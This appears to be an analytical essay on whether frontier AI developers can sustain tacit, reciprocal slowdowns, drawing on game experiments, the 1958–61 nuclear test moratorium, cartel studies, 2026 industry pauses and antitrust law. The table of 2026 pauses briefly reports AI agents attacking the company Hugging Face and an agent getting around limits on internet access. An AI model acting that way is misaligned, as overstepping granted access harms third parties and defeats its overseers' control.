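One conversation can remove much of the doubt about a rival's plan. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people, most of whom played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the chatbot GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds if they couldn't talk to it and in 84% if they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. They based their design on an experiment between humans, in which a conversation beforehand raised cooperation by 53 points and further conversations raised it more.

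*Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate threshold for players who can talk before they play, and finds that it predicts cooperation in the laboratory. Public statements by AI executives may therefore help restraint begin, even if they prove little about anyone's intentions. However, the laboratory subjects could propose a specific choice to one another, while a general call to slow down doesn't specify by how much.

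Anwar and Georgalos also found that people nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Threats that would be credible from a player who calculated perfectly may therefore be less credible from real people. If a breach in the running example led to permanent racing with a probability of one half and otherwise had no consequences, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

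### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment framed as a race between two technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. In each round, each member of a pair chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's earlier choices and position. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

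Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tied pair split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept its small earnings from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

Players also earned a few points each round (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6). These payoffs form a Deadlock, because players earn more when both choose Unsafe (2 each) than when both choose Safe (1 each). Only the risk of a setback at the end of the race can make mutual safety worth maintaining, as the expected totals for a nine-round race show.

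| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

If players had to choose one action for the whole race, the game would be a Deadlock at a maximum risk of 10% and a Stag Hunt at 60% and 90%. It would be a Prisoner's Dilemma only between about 13% and 51%, which the experiment did not test. Players who could change their choices could also choose Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, they would win by half a step, with a setback risk of about 10% in a nine-round race even at a maximum risk of 90%.

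Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The results did not support this prediction, and participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe significantly more often in that treatment than in the other two.

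The remaining findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed model, the odds that someone who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles a trigger strategy, but someone only trying to keep up with their opponent would behave the same way.

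The evidence that falling behind made people choose Unsafe more often is weaker. In the detailed model, this effect applied after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. It was barely significant when the model included each person's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often instead. The researchers caution that their analysis does not isolate cause and effect.

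We can learn little from the experiment about the danger that would make AI developers want to hold back together. Its setbacks hit only the winner, so a player could avoid them by losing. If an AI disaster would harm everyone, a developer that fell behind would still be at risk.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race in August with language models as players. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race, and changing the required answer format could alter their choices. The researchers treat the results as exploratory and specific to the models and prompts they tested, so the results are not evidence about how AI companies behave.

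### From students to companies

The students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment earned $26 on average, while a frontier developer's choice may affect hundreds of billions of dollars. It is unclear whether larger stakes would make companies more careful or more tempted to cheat. Using students may matter less, since Duffy and colleagues found similar mistakes among online workers. But neither group resembles the executives of a large company.

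Subjects in these experiments also had identical roles and knew the payoffs and the chance of another round. Developers differ in their capabilities and finances, and they must guess how their rivals value a lead. A chief executive who wants to hold back may also need the support of a board and investors. Rivals then have to judge whether the whole organisation will hold back, which makes it harder for them to be confident enough to hold back first. But companies can hire people to work out the consequences of a breach, and they know far more about one another than anonymous subjects do.

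Unlike experimental subjects, AI developers also cannot practise on dozens of earlier races. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey estimates that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. The discount factor may therefore be a poor guide to whether developers will start to hold back, even if it determines whether they could continue.

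## Have firms or states restrained themselves in this way?

We have to judge from what companies and governments said and did whether a slowdown depended on their rivals. Nobody can change one player's behaviour and see how the other reacts, as researchers can in a laboratory.

Restraint is tacit and reciprocal only if each side holds back because the other does, and would resume racing if the other resumed. Two rivals who slow down in the same month may not meet this test, because other causes can produce the same pattern:

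| Why a developer slowed down | When it would speed up again |
|---|---|
| Its own accident | When it has fixed the cause |
| A shortage of chips, power or money | When supplies arrive |
| A law | When the law changes |
| A finished project with nothing ready to follow | When the next project is ready |
| Its rival's restraint | When the rival speeds up |

A developer's advance statement of the conditions for its restraint is useful evidence, but its actions after a rival speeds up are better evidence. When restraint works, there are no breaches to respond to, so the clearest cases tend to be ones where it failed.

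### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. A first attempt failed. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a large series of tests, announced that it would stop but might resume if the other two continued. Both did, and it resumed testing on 30 September.

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union also stopped testing. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower replied that this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would not resume testing for the time being, and the Soviet tests stopped. If the United States had followed a grim trigger strategy, which permanently ends cooperation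 after one violation, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

Both sides made their restraint conditional. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test nuclear weapons unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said he would give notice first. The moratorium was therefore close to mutual restraint without an agreement. It was not purely tacit, because the governments announced their conditions and negotiated throughout. They also had other reasons to stop testing, since the public feared radioactive fallout and all three countries had tested heavily just before the moratorium.

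Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away by collecting radioactive debris and recording pressure waves. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. In August 1958, experts from both sides proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. American tests that October suggested the limit was nearer 20 kilotons, and the network was never built. The two governments also had no shared definition of a breach. During the moratorium, American scientists secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests.

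France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union could have treated the first test as a Western breach, but it did not resume testing for another 18 months. France's bombs changed the balance between the two larger powers very little, which may be why those powers continued to refrain from testing after France began.

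At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and cited the French tests among its reasons. It then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The decision looks more like a response to a rise in the temptation T than a punishment. The Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles and wanted to test new warheads, and the United States had not resumed testing.

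The American response resembled a trigger strategy, but it was slow. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961 but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. It had detected the Soviet explosions at once but not the preparations for them. An AI developer could likewise respect a limit on training runs while assembling the chips, data and code for a much larger run.

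### How long cartels last

Cartels provide more cases than a single moratorium, although their members usually make secret agreements instead of relying on expectations alone. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies from many industries and periods and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but others lasted a decade or more.

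Secret cheating was a smaller problem than one might expect from the theory. New entrants and disputes over how to adjust the arrangement when the market changed did more damage. AI developers would often face such disputes, because a limit that seemed reasonable in January might seem far too strict or too loose by June.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels prosecuted since 1990, a sample that leaves out cartels that were never caught. Cartels lasted longer if members that sold too much compensated those that sold too little. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up of their own accord. Changes in the firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. These findings suggest that concessions sustain cartels better than joint punishment does, although a cartel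 that is already failing has more occasion to retaliate.

Restraint can fail because developers expect it to. Suppose they expect it to last five years on average, after which both will race. The yearly hazard of 0.2 then has the same effect as the risk of a newcomer. With r at 0.1, the longest tolerable detection lag in the running example falls from 6.9 years to 2.3. If developers expect restraint to last only six months on average, the limit is about 17 weeks, barely longer than the 16 weeks it took for METR's findings about Anthropic's July models to become public.

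### What AI developers did in 2026

Anthropic twice tied its pace to its rivals' in the first half of 2026. Its scaling policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In February it dropped the policy's promise to pause development whenever those safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

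*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by late June, Anthropic had also written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is the closest any of the companies came to announcing a reciprocal strategy. No rival met the condition, so we don't know whether Anthropic would have followed through.

In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

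Developers did hold back some of their work during the year:

| When | What the developer held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: its Mythos model | The model was too dangerous to release |
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Alignment and security |
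| Late September | OpenAI: training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic: the main training run for its next model | Alignment and security |

*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August measures, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause. In each case the developer gave its own reason and did not make its actions conditional on what its rivals did. Several companies can still slow down at once if the same event alarms them. Amodei wrote that OpenAI's incident was one of two things that convinced him to call for a slower pace, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

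Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever others did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that under the essay, any slowdown still depended on others. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reproduces. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported the direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

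Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's step. But the promise was about openness, and OpenAI could keep it without slowing its training.

The White House accord of 29 September sets no limit on pace either. It asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal verification team, use an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord's 308 words contain no deadlines or penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States had announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government promised to slow down, and the Associated Press reported days later that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

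### Whether anyone slowed because a rival did

Anthropic's delay in November is the most useful case for the test, because at least one rival kept going. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

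Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mostly reposts other sites. If Anthropic's restraint had depended on Google's, those releases should have ended it. Instead, Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security work was not good enough by January. The releases are weak evidence of what Google was training, but Anthropic did not claim that Google was holding back.

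The delay was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, although it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Another possible explanation is therefore that Anthropic wanted to look responsible to investors,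 though the delay could also have worried them.

Amodei has not made clear how he would respond to restraint by everyone else. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant developer. His answer would help rivals judge whether their own restraint could change Anthropic's pace.

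On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

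OpenAI also published its own perplexity measurements on a logarithmic scale, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

Rivals could not yet use this measure to check one another. The published figures are averages per token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 119. If the first divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 170, their average errors are 0.92 and 0.70, so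 the second would seem close to the limit although it is no better than the first.

Measuring the error per character would remove this difference. But OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, without its perplexity falling.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI can surpass people. Eleven weeks after the first essay, the United States had no new law and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. By early December, there was no public evidence that any company had slowed its development because another had.

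### When parallel restraint becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but it does not stop rivals from watching each other and independently choosing the same course. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, beyond parallel conduct alone.

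However, an agreement does not have to be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions. The Court found a conspiracy because the distributors knew the chain was proposing joint action and went along with it.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own,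 which Huamani describes as the line between individual accountability and collective restraint. None of the posts named a pace that the companies could have agreed on, which is one difficulty for the plaintiffs. The case was still pending in mid-November.

Companies that meet the test for tacit restraint face a legal problem. American courts treat conduct as possible evidence of an agreement if it would harm a company that acted alone but benefit it if its rivals did the same. Restraint in the running example fits that description, because a company earns 0 if it holds back alone and 3 if its rivals hold back too. Courts give such evidence less weight in industries with few firms, where rivals respond to each other anyway. Even so, a company's lawyers would prefer that it attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns, so that explanation alone doesn't show that rivals played no part.

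European law is broader because it also prohibits "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for restricting technical development. Between 2009 and 2014, they and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. All three had equipment that could remove more nitrogen oxides than the law required, and they let one another know that none would compete by exceeding the legal requirement. They also agreed on the size of the cleaning-fluid tanks. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

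The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets. The carmakers' restraint left the public with dirtier air, whereas slower AI development might make people safer, but in both cases rivals assure one another that they will do less than they could. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' discussions, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tanks, which suggests that AI developers could develop common safety tests more easily than a common limit on the pace of development.

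### Proposed protections and the fear of collusion

American courts usually weigh a business agreement's benefits against its harms, under the "rule of reason", but they condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead argues in Lawfare that courts might treat a formal joint pause as per se illegal because it resembles an agreement among competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a similar danger.

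Felstead compares versions of a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and high if they sign an agreement. The scheme is easier to defend if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.

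Features such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Developers who restrain themselves tacitly avoid this legal risk only by forgoing the discussions that would settle what counts as a breach.

A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks courts might be more receptive to a safety defence for AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction. But a company testing this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

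Felstead's two Lawfare articles, of which Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is the earlier, discuss several remedies:

| Proposal | What it would do | Its limit for a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason and end triple damages for approved pauses | The act now excludes agreements to restrict output |
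| Extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempt the sharing of information about AI risks | Developers could share warnings but not fix a pace |
| Issue new federal guidelines | Show which kinds of cooperation officials accept | State attorneys general could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Give companies its view of one specific plan | The view covers only that plan |
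| Require pauses by law | Make a pause a legal duty instead of a conspiracy | Congress would have to act |

The companies asked for different protections. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

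Antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports these views. It adds that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information, a possible model, does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

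Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because restraint could appeal to developers for its profits as well as its safety benefits. Developers that slowed down together could spend less on computing and feel less pressure to cut prices. Meetings about safety would also give them a chance to discuss prices or customers, much as the carmakers' engineers used technical meetings to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust.

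Felstead opposes a general exemption for this reason. He proposes that the law permit limits on output only if developers can show that the limits reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would be public and open to review, and each permission would expire after a set time. These terms would make it harder for developers to sustain a slowdown meant mainly to protect their profits.
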